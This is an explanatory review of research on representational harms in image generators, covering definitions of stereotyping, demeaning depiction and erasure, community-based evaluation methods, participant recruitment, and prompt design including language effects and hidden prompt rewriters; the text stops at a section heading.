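# Representational Harms in Image Generators: Finding Them with Affected Communities and Relating the Findings to Automated Measures

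## What representational harm is and how image generators cause it

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is an AI model that produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include DALL-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. People use them to make advertisements, logos, teaching materials and art, and *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 34 million images are generated a day. When a prompt involves people, as in "an Indian wedding" or "a doctor at work", the picture also depicts a social group. Representational harm is harm that a system causes by how it portrays such a group or by failing to portray it.

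### How a generator turns a prompt into pictures

Developers train image generators on large collections of pictures and captions from the web. Many generators are diffusion models. To train one, software adds random noise to a captioned picture, step by step, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse the process by estimating which part of a noisy picture is noise, given the caption. From many examples, the network learns which shapes, colours, clothes and backgrounds tend to accompany which words. To produce a new picture, the generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, with the prompt guiding each step.

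Each run starts from different noise, so one prompt produces a range of pictures. The prompt also leaves most of each picture open. "A doctor at work" does not specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, or the country, so the generator fills these in with whatever its training made likely. A model's cultural default is the culture it depicts when a prompt names no culture, or only a wider region.

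The images a generator is likely to produce depend on whose pictures are on the web and who captioned them. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, cite earlier research that found social stereotypes and hierarchies in web-scale datasets. Geographic figures are available for ImageNet, an older collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers used to train software to recognise what a picture contains. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, report that about 45% of its images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Software trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising a "bridegroom", for instance, when the photograph came from Pakistan or India. These findings concern recognition software, so they illustrate how skewed data leads to skewed results but do not measure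 the skew in any image generator.

Developers can also go wrong when they deliberately change the range of pictures a generator produces. Google's Gemini returned racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers, and Kiden and colleagues attribute this to an effort to enforce diversity regardless of what the user had asked for.

An image generator can produce many different pictures from the same prompt, so a harm can lie in one picture or only in the pattern across many. For example, two hundred pictures of doctors without a woman among them associate the profession with men, but nobody could detect this from any one picture. Other pictures insult a group on their own, however rarely they appear. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, find both ideas in the research literature and add harm through absence, where a group never appears or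 appears only with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group.

### Representational and allocative harm

The term "representational harm" comes from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, which contrasted it with allocative harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups, as when a hiring program wrongly rejects women. Representational harm concerns how people come to see a group, and hence the group's standing in society.

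Representational harm can occur without allocative harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, describe an applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk but still suitable for a loan. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but may come away with a lower opinion of themselves, perhaps because of a mistaken rating. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that in many cases representational harm contributes to allocative harm, and cites the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who showed how stereotypes can be used to justify oppression. For example, an employer who has only ever seen a group in menial roles may hire its members only for those roles.

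Crawford's 2017 list of representational harms, as given in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), consists of stereotyping, under-representation, denigration, failures of recognition, and "ex-nomination", a term from cultural theory for treating a dominant group as a norm that doesn't need to be named. Later lists overlap heavily with it, and four types recur in research on images.

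**Stereotyping** attaches an over-general belief to a group. In *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) held focus groups in which 25 Indian participants watched Stable Diffusion produce pictures from their own prompts. In all four pictures for "Middle-class Indian family", the women appeared to wear saris, while many of the men wore Western clothes. A prompt for "Indian people in Western attire" still produced mostly women in saris. Ghosh and colleagues classify these pictures as exoticism, which they define as overusing a few striking features of a culture instead of showing it in accurate detail.

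**Demeaning** depictions suggest that a group deserves less respect than others. A notorious case comes from image tagging, in which software labels existing pictures rather than generating new ones. Google Photos tagged an image of Black people as "gorillas". Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that neither the tag nor the photograph is objectionable alone. The pairing is demeaning because of a long history of dehumanising Black people through that comparison. An image generator would do the same harm if it drew Black people with an animal's features. Milder cases also count, such as tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as a "costume".

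**Erasure** is the absence of a group, or of what is distinctive about it, where it should appear. In an example from Katzman and colleagues, a tagging system erases Judaism because its vocabulary includes "Bible" but it has no tag for a menorah. Participants in the Indian focus groups saw something similar in generated pictures of food that put common breakfast dishes from different parts of India on a single plate. Ghosh and colleagues classify this as cultural misappropriation, the appearance of details from one culture or subculture in the depiction of another, but combining the dishes also erases the differences between regional cuisines.

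Erasure is hard to establish because every picture leaves most things out. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that a claim of erasure always involves a comparison, in which something receives less emphasis than it would in an alternative that does less to reproduce an unjust social or historical pattern. A critic must therefore specify what is missing and from where, what information the output should have reflected, which unjust pattern is at stake, and what the alternative would look like. The paper is about language systems, but its requirements fit the breakfast plate well enough. A critic would have to name the missing regional cuisines, argue that a generator could reasonably represent them, and describe a better picture, perhaps one that shows a single region's breakfast and presents it as that region's.

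**Worse service** means that a system works less well for some groups or takes them more effort to use. The focus-group participants reworded their prompts to get rid of the saris and other exotic touches, without success. Kiden and colleagues follow a scheme by Renee Shelby and others that lists quality of service as a separate kind of harm from representational and allocative harms, while Ghosh and colleagues count it among the representational harms that their participants perceived. The two are hard to separate because a user who cannot get a picture of an Indian woman in a business suit has received both a stereotype and poor service.

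### What makes a depiction harmful

Researchers agree about many of these examples but disagree about where the harm occurs. Some place it in the output itself, so the family portrait with its saris is harmful as soon as it exists. Others say the harm begins when someone who sees the portrait comes to think or feel differently.

By Katzman and colleagues' definition, a system causes representational harm when it casts some groups as inferior and so helps keep them in a subordinate position in the social hierarchy. On this account, the harm is to the standing of the whole group and affects every member. Although standing is a fact about society, Katzman and colleagues look for the harm in what systems produce. They review five families of measurement, including searching for pre-identified offensive words, comparing how often different groups appear with a given attribute, and changing one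 detail of a picture to see whether the output changes. They find that each family can be used to measure each type of harm, so a result means little until the researcher states which harm it is supposed to capture. To apply this approach to the saris, a researcher would generate many pictures of Indian families and compare how often women and men wear traditional dress.

Chien and Danks object that nearly all existing definitions of representational harm stop at observable behaviour. The only exception in their literature survey was the harm of denying people the chance to identify themselves. They argue that the usual approach assumes people believe the negative associations they encounter, and so ignores critical reasoning and personal experience. They add that an association can be permissible. For example, an algorithm that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe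 the economy correctly, and deleting the association could lead lenders to approve loans without suitable support. They define representational harm as changes to people's beliefs, attention and feelings that may go on to injure someone.

A researcher who took this view would study viewers. Psychologists already have questionnaires for many of the relevant effects. Chien and Danks, for example, match the Social Phobia Inventory to increased social anxiety and the Perceived Cohesion Scale to conflict within a group. The researcher could show the sari pictures to Indian women and to people who have never been to India, and compare each group with others who saw more varied pictures. Doing this routinely would be difficult. Chien and Danks expect that surveys after every use of a system would irritate users and distort their answers, and that researchers will often measure changes in behaviour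 instead and treat them as evidence of psychological change.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to put outputs and effects into one scheme. They draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who treated speaking as a way of acting. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters certain words, makes a request (the illocutionary act), and gets another person to pass the salt (a perlocutionary effect). Corvi and colleagues classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts of a system, and representational harm as their effect, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy.

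This allows them to define each type by the comparison it draws between groups:

- A stereotyping act presents the members of a group as alike and as different from others, and treats the shared trait as a mark of authentic membership.
- A demeaning act also sets a group apart and disempowers it, without making the trait a test of membership.
- An erasing act presents a hierarchy as simpler than it is, for example by treating several groups as the same.

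To apply these definitions, a researcher would write guidelines for annotators, who would classify outputs one by one. Corvi and colleagues developed the scheme for language only, and images are harder to classify. A single sentence such as "Indian women wear saris" can generalise about Indian women, but a picture of one woman in a sari does not. The generalisation appears only across the whole set of images, and the scheme does not yet cover distributions of images.

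The scheme also does not answer Chien and Danks's main complaint. Corvi and colleagues hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched the moment a system reproduces it. Under this definition, researchers can identify harm from outputs alone, without showing that any viewer's beliefs changed. Corvi and colleagues do recognise further effects that cannot be seen in outputs. They write that whether people withdraw from public life is probably best studied by observing behaviour over time under different experimental conditions. Researchers who only classify outputs can establish how often a kind of picture occurs, but without experiments with viewers they have a weak basis for claims about its effects on self-image.

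Engelmann and Susser question a different assumption, that bad depictions are a problem because they are inaccurate. They argue that the boundaries of social groups are disputed and change over time, so there is often no fixed original to compare a picture with. Accurate pictures can also do damage. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctor" returned mostly men and searches for "nurse" mostly women. These results roughly matched the American professions at the time, but still reinforced ideas about who belongs in each. Engelmann and Susser instead draw on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, for whom justice requires that all adults can interact as peers. By this standard, an inaccurate picture is unjust when it helps to lower a group's standing. This test distinguishes a jacket with the wrong number of buttons from a portrayal that marks people as backward, which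 an accuracy score alone cannot do. The test is much harder to apply, and Engelmann and Susser accept that no technical procedure will settle which depictions are unjust, so people have to debate the question publicly.

### Regimes of representation and Orientalism

Studies that show generated images to the people depicted often interpret their responses using older theories of film, photography and journalism. The most important source is Stuart Hall, a Jamaican-born British cultural theorist who understood representation as the making and sharing of meaning about the social world. Qadri and colleagues took the term "regime of representation" from him for their 2023 study of South Asia. It means a dominant system of images, symbols and stories that shapes how others see a group, typically one that is already marginalized. For example, when films, news reports and travel posters all repeat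 the figure of the snake charmer, it comes to stand for India.

Hall, like the French critic Roland Barthes, also distinguished an image's denotation, its literal subject, from its connotation, the symbolic or emotional meaning, which may differ between viewers and from what the maker intended. A sari in a family portrait denotes a garment. To one viewer it connotes a festive occasion, and to another the idea that Indian women live by tradition while Indian men have moved on. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, draw on this work when they contrast "thin" evaluation, which checks what is visible in an image, with "thick" evaluation, which assesses what the image means to the people depicted.

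Orientalism is the regime that matters most for South Asia. The literary scholar Edward Said used the word for a system of thought and writing about the East that took shape in the nineteenth century. As Qadri and colleagues summarise it in the 2023 study, Western writers merged the many cultures of Asia into a single "Orient" and described it as backward, passive and sexualised. This description set Europe apart from a strange, inferior East and so made colonial control look reasonable. Its themes persist in contemporary media that portray the subcontinent as poor and diseased, or its women as exotic and submissive. Ghosh and colleagues trace the same habits through Hollywood and quote the film director Satyajit Ray's phrase for them, "the false-exotic".

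Such regimes also come from within the society they depict. Ghosh and colleagues describe how popular Hindi cinema has presented the typical Indian as Hindu and northern, has often cast Muslims as violent antagonists, and has either rarely shown the north-east or used it as romantic scenery. A generator that learns from the web absorbs both outsiders' and insiders' portrayals, and can repeat them at great volume in response to prompts that contain nothing demeaning.

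The theory can explain why a participant finds a picture both familiar and insulting, but it cannot identify which training images or prompt words produced the picture. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of individual words in their 2023 study and so could say little about why particular depictions emerged.

### Why researchers ask the people depicted

If part of an image's harm lies in its connotation, people who don't know the connotation will miss it. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to collect examples of harmful generated images. Some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft. A reviewer in California would have had no reason to flag it, and software that searches for nudity or blood would not have detected it.

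Outsiders may also choose the wrong things to measure. Many automated checks of diversity classify the skin tone of the people in a picture, but Qadri and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that skin tone is not an important social division in every culture. Hiring anonymous online workers to score pictures does not solve this, since they may lack the experience to recognise what a detail means to the group depicted. The need for local knowledge is even clearer with erasure, because only someone who knows what should be in a picture can notice that it is missing. If the harm includes damage to self-image, as Chien and Danks hold, the people depicted are the ones who feel it. Chien and Danks call involving affected communities essential to identifying potential harms, and expect representational harm to require deeper engagement than allocative harm, much of which researchers can spot from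 outside those communities.

Still, a community's judgment is not final. Members of a group disagree with one another, and Engelmann and Susser ask who among them has the authority to decide what misrepresents it. Following Fraser, they would also reject a group's preferred depiction if it kept some members, such as women, in a lower position. The people depicted are also poorly placed to judge how the images affect other people's beliefs, so researchers would have to study those other people to find out.

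## Choosing participants and deciding who can speak for a community

Most studies that show generated images to the people depicted are small, with roughly 15 to 40 participants. Random sampling works badly at that size. For example, a subgroup that makes up 5% of a population would be missing from more than a quarter of random samples of 25 people. Researchers therefore often use purposive sampling, which means choosing participants for their knowledge or experience. Their choices affect the findings, because a mistake about a region or a religion may go unnoticed if no participant knows it well.

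### Drawing the boundary

Researchers first have to decide which people count as one community. For their 2023 study of South Asia, Qadri and colleagues defined communities by country and recruited people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. The three countries share much of their history and some customs and languages, but each has its own institutions, such as schools, and has developed its own understanding of its culture. Qadri and colleagues thought their Indian participants were unlikely to know the traditions of regional groups in Pakistan.

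National borders are a poor way to categorise some subjects, such as food. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, describe World Wide Dishes, a volunteer project that collected pictures and descriptions of food for testing AI models. They note that the Semliki River, between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, has changed course many times in recent decades, leaving some groups in a different country. The project therefore asked contributors for a dish's region and cultural group as well as its country.

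Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) defined communities more narrowly in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They worked with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom and with current and former residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The Indian participants discussed objects specific to their own state, such as the snake boats that race at Kerala's water festivals, which few people in Tamil Nadu would know well. Asking only Keralans makes sense for an object like this, but there would be no reason to limit participants that way for "an Indian family".

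Defining a community more narrowly doesn't necessarily make it more uniform. Qadri and colleagues note that researchers could narrow their focus from South Asians to Indians to Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and still hide inequalities among Dalits. Researchers therefore have to choose participants carefully however narrowly they define the community.

### Deciding who knows a culture

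In the 2023 study, participants could qualify through lived experience, professional work or academic study, and did not have to be citizens or residents of the country. Ghosh and colleagues accepted adults who identified as Indian because they had grown up in India or had not lived abroad for more than ten years. Kiden and colleagues held workshops on how to evaluate images before running their own evaluation, and 29 of the 34 attendees described themselves as experts in a relevant field.

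Experts notice things that others miss. A curator, for instance, may recognise that a picture gets a painter's style wrong. But experts are also highly educated, and may know little about how others in their country live.

Emigrants know their culture and have often seen how foreigners stereotype it, but their knowledge of daily life there may be out of date. In the Nigerian group that Kiden and colleagues assembled, only one of the three evaluators still lived in Nigeria. Irish evaluators living abroad took more offence than those living in Ireland at repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness. Researchers who include both emigrants and residents should record where each person lives so that readers can tell the two groups' reactions apart.

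Even people who live in a country know only part of it. At a workshop Qadri and colleagues ran in Pakistan for the 2025 paper, two participants described quite different ways of celebrating the festival of Nauroz, and a third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat each participant as an expert on their own experience, not as a representative of everyone who shares their identity.

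### One recruitment in numbers

For the 2023 study, Qadri and colleagues emailed academic mailing lists for South Asian studies and computing, cultural institutions in the three countries, and their own professional contacts. From the 219 responses, they excluded people who had visited a country only as tourists and spam replies, which they recognised by errors such as misidentified provinces or languages. They also excluded current employees of major technology firms, although all four researchers worked at Google. They invited 52 people, and 36 took part: 15 for Pakistan, 13 for India and 8 for Bangladesh.

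The 36 participants came from ten language groups and fourteen regional groups, but their occupations were much less varied. Seventeen were academic researchers, nine worked in museums, the arts or other cultural fields, and only ten took part on the basis of lived experience alone. Twenty were between 25 and 34, and nobody was over 54.

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically recruit for caste, class or ethnic and linguistic identity. They also required participants to speak English and relied on academic networks, so they think their participants may largely come from the urban upper classes. A Punjabi farmer who spoke no English could not have taken part, although one of the prompts asked for "a scene from village life in Punjab in the spring". The sample covered ten language groups, but university-educated city dwellers from all ten could miss the same errors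 in a picture of a village.

### Other ways to find people

Ghosh and colleagues found their 25 participants by advertising through their social networks and in public places. Nine came from southern India and one from central India. Only one identified as north-eastern, and none were Muslim. The researchers did not seek out people of particular identities, partly to avoid adding their own bias and partly because they did not want to ask marginalised people to "perform their marginalization" for them. This concern is reasonable, but open advertising has biases too, and it left the study with almost nobody from some of the groups whose erasure it reports. Other Indians therefore had to point out what was missing.

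For the 2025 paper, local partners in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India advised Qadri and colleagues on which social differences mattered in each country. A single list of minorities would not have fit all three countries, since Hindus are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. The researchers selected 15 people per country, of whom 11 took part in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and all 15 in India. Of all these methods, this one deals most directly with missing groups, but it depends heavily on the partners' judgment, and recruitment started partly from their professional contacts and past research participants.

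Kiden and colleagues came from several continents and served as the first evaluators, judging images of their own countries. Each then recruited two or three more people from the same culture by convenience sampling, which means taking whoever is easy to reach. The 16 outside evaluators, 13 of them women, covered eight countries. The method is quick, and the researcher who leads each discussion understands the cultural references. But people tend to know others like themselves. The Irish and Pakistani groups consisted entirely of women in the same age range, and Kiden and colleagues suggest that this may be why their members agreed so closely.

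Rastogi and colleagues wanted to recruit outside the largest cities, so they partnered with four universities, in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Kano in Nigeria and Cape Coast in Ghana. Each could recruit up to 200 students to write prompts that would draw out harmful images, with up to 15 faculty members supervising them. A total of 524 people submitted examples. Recruiting there brought in new regions, but every participant was a student, so people who had never been to university were left out. The training materials were also in English. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the students were younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours.

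World Wide Dishes relied on "community ambassadors", who came from the regions they covered and asked people there to contribute. Hall and colleagues found that social media posts brought in fewer contributions than personal requests, even when an ambassador wrote the posts. Ambassadors could also spot gaps in the contributions. One realised that the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups, had contributed little, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website.

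*The World Wide recipe* (2024), an earlier paper on the project, reports 201 contributors for 106 countries, or about two per country, but they were spread very unevenly. At one point the project's public leaderboard listed 22 contributors for Nigeria and one for the Philippines, who had supplied all 33 Filipino dishes. One person can reliably list 33 dishes that Filipinos eat, but can't reliably say which dishes most Filipinos would choose to represent them.

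### Grouping the participants

Qadri and colleagues held separate discussions for each country in 2023, with seven to nine people in each discussion. They wanted participants to feel at ease with one another and focus on the culture they knew best, and they were aware of the political tension between the three countries.

Ghosh and colleagues assigned their Indian participants to five groups of five at random rather than by region. They feared that like-minded people would agree too quickly and have only shallow conversations. In a mixed group, someone from the south can point out that a breakfast presented as Indian is specifically North Indian.

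Mixing works less well when a region has very few participants. Only one participant came from central India, so four of the five groups had nobody from there, and in the fifth that person had to speak for the whole region. Ghosh and colleagues warn that treating individuals as expert representatives of a culture can erase its variety, which is the fault they find in the image generator. Placing at least two people from such a region in the same group would be better, because they could disagree with each other. Each of these studies used only one arrangement, so they do not show how much the grouping changed what people said.

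### Payment and unpaid work

Qadri and colleagues paid each participant in the 2023 study the local equivalent of $300 for two 90-minute sessions and a survey between them. Rastogi and colleagues paid the universities an average of $120 to $150 per student or supervisor for a project planned to last 12 weeks. Each university chose its own terms. The two in India paid students a fixed amount and set weekly quotas, while those in Nigeria and Ghana paid per prompt and added incentives such as certificates or internet data. Paying per prompt may encourage students to submit many similar examples. The work also exposed students to disturbing pictures, and the fee did not compensate them for this. The project paid for a counsellor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service.

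World Wide Dishes did not pay its contributors because Hall and colleagues had no money for it, though they would have preferred to. Some ambassadors became selective about whom they approached, since they were asking friends and relatives to work for free, and some worried that they were exploiting people's goodwill.

An entry could also take more work than the finished record shows. Contributors phoned their mothers and grandmothers to ask how to prepare a dish, and ambassadors answered questions on their personal WhatsApp accounts. Some of this work was lost because the project had to delete submissions when it had no clear right to use the photograph. The project credited contributors by name with their permission, and two especially committed ambassadors became core organisers. Such credit helps people building research careers much more than it helps a grandmother who explained a recipe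 over the phone.

### Why anonymous crowdworkers are a weak substitute

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks online, often through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They can rate thousands of images quickly, which a workshop cannot do. But if they are anonymous, a researcher who asks them whether a sari looks right for Maharashtra cannot tell whether they have ever been there.

A separate problem is that crowdworkers usually answer on scales that researchers have already fixed. Qadri and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that researchers may dismiss judgments that do not fit these categories or mistake them for something else. If the form covers only realism and skin tone, a worker has nowhere to report that nobody goes boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. In a discussion, a participant can say so, and others can add to it or object.

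Crowdwork platforms also leave out everyone who does not do this work, including many older people. Hall and colleagues add that companies may treat a shared account as fraud, although a household with one computer may have to share one. This policy is especially unsuitable for collecting cultural knowledge, since people often need to ask their relatives.

Most of these faults come from anonymity and fixed questions, not from paying people over the internet. A researcher could check workers' backgrounds, pay them properly and let them write comments. That panel would be useful for counting how often a known problem occurs, but it would still be worse at finding new problems without discussion among its members.

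### What a small sample can show

A few dozen people, chosen by researchers and mostly well educated, cannot statistically represent more than a billion Indians. If 15 of 25 randomly selected participants disliked a picture, the share of the population who dislike it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With a purposive sample, there is no sound way to calculate such a range.

The usual reply is that these studies aim to find out which failures exist, not how common they are. If one person from Dhaka shows that a generated picture of the national mosque has none of the real building's features, the generator has failed, and more participants would not change that. Qadri and colleagues say that measuring frequency was outside the scope of their 2023 study. In their 2025 paper, they say they aim for "transferability" instead of generalisability, which means describing the setting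 and participants so that other researchers can judge whether the findings might apply elsewhere.

This reply works well for factual errors such as the mosque. It works less well when a participant says that a picture is demeaning, because another member of the same community may sincerely disagree. A small study can then show that some people object, and why, but not that the community as a whole does. Such a study is even weaker evidence that a problem is absent. For example, pictures of Eid may have problems that a group with no Muslims doesn't notice.

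The reply also doesn't establish how often a generator produces a given failure or how many members of the community mind it. Researchers have to generate and check many more images to measure how often the failure occurs, and survey the community to find out how many people mind it. They can use a workshop to decide what to count in the images and what to ask in the survey.

### Consultation and decision-making power

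Researchers who consult people ask for their views but make the decisions themselves. Participants have real power only if they can change or stop the research. Qadri and colleagues call their 2023 study "community-centered rather than participatory" because participants suggested prompts but the researchers chose which images to show. The researchers hope that communities will help set the research agenda and analyse the results in future work.

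Consultation can still have a large effect. Kiden and colleagues planned to turn a list of cultural elements into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing image generators. Workshop participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test, and the researchers dropped the plan in favour of discussions within each community. The participants could not have forced this change if the researchers had disagreed.

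Johnson and colleagues observe that participants usually join an evaluation only at the end, to rate a model's output. In their own project, community members helped define a good depiction before anyone built the measure. However, research team members from each community had already chosen the objects, so participants could say how to draw a snake boat but not whether boats were the right subject.

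World Wide Dishes went further in sharing control. Its first organiser, a South African researcher at Oxford, invited people from contributing communities to lead the project with her and write up the results. On advice from ambassadors and contributors, the team added questions to the form, shortened the consent document and made the website work on slow mobile connections. But Hall and colleagues report that nine of the paper's eleven authors are machine-learning researchers. The project extended control from one university to a wider group of African and other researchers, but gave much less of it to the people who sent in the dishes.

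All of this concerns control over research, but the companies that build image generators still control the products. Participants in workshops held by Kiden and colleagues wanted communities to keep control of their cultural data. One proposed that a generator should refuse to depict a community that does not want to appear. A research team can grant that only if the company agrees to change its model.

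## Preparing the prompts and images that participants will judge

An image generator can produce any number of pictures of "an Indian wedding", but participants will see only a few. The findings therefore depend on who wrote the prompts, which generator produced the pictures and how the researchers chose among them.

### Who writes the prompts

For their 2023 study of South Asia, Qadri and colleagues collected prompt ideas from participants but wrote the final prompts themselves. Between the two discussion sessions, each participant suggested five prompts, such as "People playing cricket in streets of Balochistan", and explained why each mattered. Participants also listed festivals, landmarks, artists, historical figures and stories worth testing. The researchers tried out prompts, reworded some, merged others, and ended up with 120. They randomly assigned each prompt to two of four image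 generators and kept the first two pictures each generator produced. Each participant reviewed the pictures for four or five prompts, 16 to 20 pictures in total.

This method covers many subjects that an outsider might not think of, such as Pakistani truck art. But the 36 people reviewed only four or five prompts each, so there were at most 180 reviews, or fewer than two per prompt on average, although others could comment in the group discussion. The researchers also decided which suggestions to use, and they did not try to cover different kinds of subject evenly.

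Ghosh and colleagues gave participants more influence over the prompts. Members of each Indian focus group wrote down prompts at the start of the session. While the group chatted about how they used AI, the researchers picked the most common suggestions, then ran them in Stable Diffusion 2.1 in front of everyone. Participants could ask for follow-up prompts after seeing the results. Choosing common suggestions makes it likely that most of the group will have something to say, but it favours subjects that most members share, so a festival known to only one person would rarely be chosen.

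In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) had participants write all the prompts. The 21 participants, who had a wide range of disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs, chose their own topics and edited their prompts much as they would at home. This let the researchers learn which terms people use for themselves and see that rewording a prompt mostly failed to improve the picture. However, it also makes participants' responses harder to compare. If two people write different prompts and one is happier with the results, the reason could be the prompt, the pictures or the person.

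Kiden and colleagues took the opposite approach and used fixed templates, such as "Generate an image of a birthday party in [country]". They filled in 13 templates for eight countries and generated three pictures from each prompt, for a total of 312. Evaluators wrote down what they expected before they saw any of the pictures. Because only the name of the place or culture changes, researchers can compare the ratings for Uganda with those for Switzerland. But people in each country have to judge the templates' subjects, even if other subjects matter more to them.

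Prompts written by participants are better for finding problems, and templates are better for comparing groups or generators. A project with enough time could use both, first letting participants write freely and then writing templates to test for the problems they find.

### Wording that causes failures of its own

Qadri and colleagues tested prompts in advance to remove failures unrelated to culture, so that participants could spend their time on cultural ones. For example, "A day in Lahore" might produce pictures of daylight instead of the city. When the researchers changed the prompt to "People spending their day in Lahore", the pictures showed what the generator associated with daily life there.

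Researchers can remove too much this way. If "A day in Paris" produced Parisian streets while "A day in Lahore" produced only daylight, the failure would be cultural after all, because the generator would be depicting one city better than the other. Researchers can easily check for this by running the same wording with a place that the generator depicts well.

Combining suggestions in one prompt makes failures harder to explain. Qadri and colleagues sometimes combined a garment and an artist by asking for the garment painted in the artist's style. If the image looks wrong, the generator may have failed to recognise the style even though it could draw the garment correctly without it. The team therefore kept many prompts that named only one thing. Johnson and colleagues instead varied the amount of detail. Some prompts gave only an object's name, and others added a description by a researcher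 on the team who belonged to the community. If the description corrects the image, the generator could draw the object but had not associated it with its name.

Templates can also elicit the stereotypes that researchers are looking for. Several of those used by Kiden and colleagues include the word "typical" or "traditional", and a generator that shows old-fashioned clothes for "a traditional celebration" is arguably following the prompt. Even neutral wording can be ambiguous. One Irish evaluator thought the generator had interpreted "a birthday party in Ireland" as a request for an Irish-themed party. A researcher could test this with the prompt "a child's birthday party at a house in Dublin".

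### Prompts with and without a named culture

Researchers can find a generator's cultural default only with prompts that leave the culture unspecified. Qadri and colleagues' prompts included "A genius at work", which names no culture, and "An affluent South Asian family", which names only a region. If the pictures for the regional prompt all look North Indian, for example, the generator's default for South Asia is North India. Other prompts were more specific, such as one about "Deshi people" celebrating the Bengali new year ("Deshi" is a South Asian word for people or things from home).

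The comparison is clearest when two prompts differ only in the name of the culture. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) wrote 280 everyday prompts in English, such as "a living room", and made 31 versions of each that named a place, such as "a living room in Italy", for a total of 8,960 prompts including the originals. They translated most of these versions, for example the one for Italy into Italian, so most pairs differ in language as well. Only the English versions, for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, isolate the effect of naming a place.

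If the generator allows it, researchers can also use the same random noise for both prompts in a pair, so that any difference between the two images comes from the wording.

### The language of the prompt

Ghosh and colleagues and Kiden and colleagues used only English prompts, although many people in the countries they studied would write in another language. The language of a prompt can change the resulting image a great deal. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested what happens when a prompt's language suggests one culture and its meaning another, as when someone asks in Hindi for a photo of a German person. They combined 171 cultural identities with short templates, had native speakers translate the prompts from English into 13 other languages, and ran them through seven image generators.

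To score a picture, they compared it with two averages, one of all the pictures made from Hindi prompts and one of all the pictures of Germans. If it was closer to the Hindi average, the prompt's language had affected the picture more than the prompt's meaning had. In six of the seven generators, language had a strong effect for at least two languages, and the resulting pictures were often stereotypical. Four of the seven were not advertised as multilingual, so they may have extracted little from a Hindi prompt beyond its language.

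Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) report a different problem in *Where Culture Fades*. Prompts in various languages often produced pictures that looked culturally neutral or closer to what an English prompt would give. A researcher therefore can't assume that translating a prompt will make the picture either more local or more stereotypical. The safest course is to run each prompt in English and in the language participants would use, and to show them both sets of pictures. An English-only study can still show what English-speaking users get.

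### Products that rewrite prompts

In many commercial products, a language model expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator, and the user usually doesn't see the new version. Urman and colleagues collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", it added a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

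To test whether such additions change the pictures, Urman and colleagues ran the original and rewritten prompts through two image generators that have no rewriter. They used the four countries with English prompts and had another AI model describe the pictures. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of the Australian pictures only when the prompts had been rewritten. India was a partial exception because bindis and dhotis appeared even with the original prompts, though the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This is good evidence that rewriting can cause stereotypes by itself, although the main test covered only one company's rewriter and four countries.

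Suppose, then, that participants object to a koala in a picture of a politician. Without the rewritten prompt, researchers cannot tell whether the koala came from the image generator or from the rewriter, and a developer who retrained the generator might fix nothing. Access to the rewritten text varies:

- OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that its main model revises prompts automatically, and that developers can read the revised text.
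- Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* page says that developers can switch the rewriter off for Imagen, but that the software returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words.
- xAI stopped returning rewritten prompts around March 2026, according to Urman and colleagues, who had to drop its product from their study.

Researchers should leave the prompt rewriter on if they want to know what ordinary users see, and save its text where they can. If they want to know what the image generator has learned, they should switch the rewriter off or use a generator without one.

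Products may also refuse prompts on some subjects more often than others. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the Chinese-language political prompts about mainland China, compared with under 17% for the English-speaking countries. Replacing refused prompts without reporting it would hide this difference, so researchers should report how many prompts failed and on which subjects.

### Live generation or prepared images

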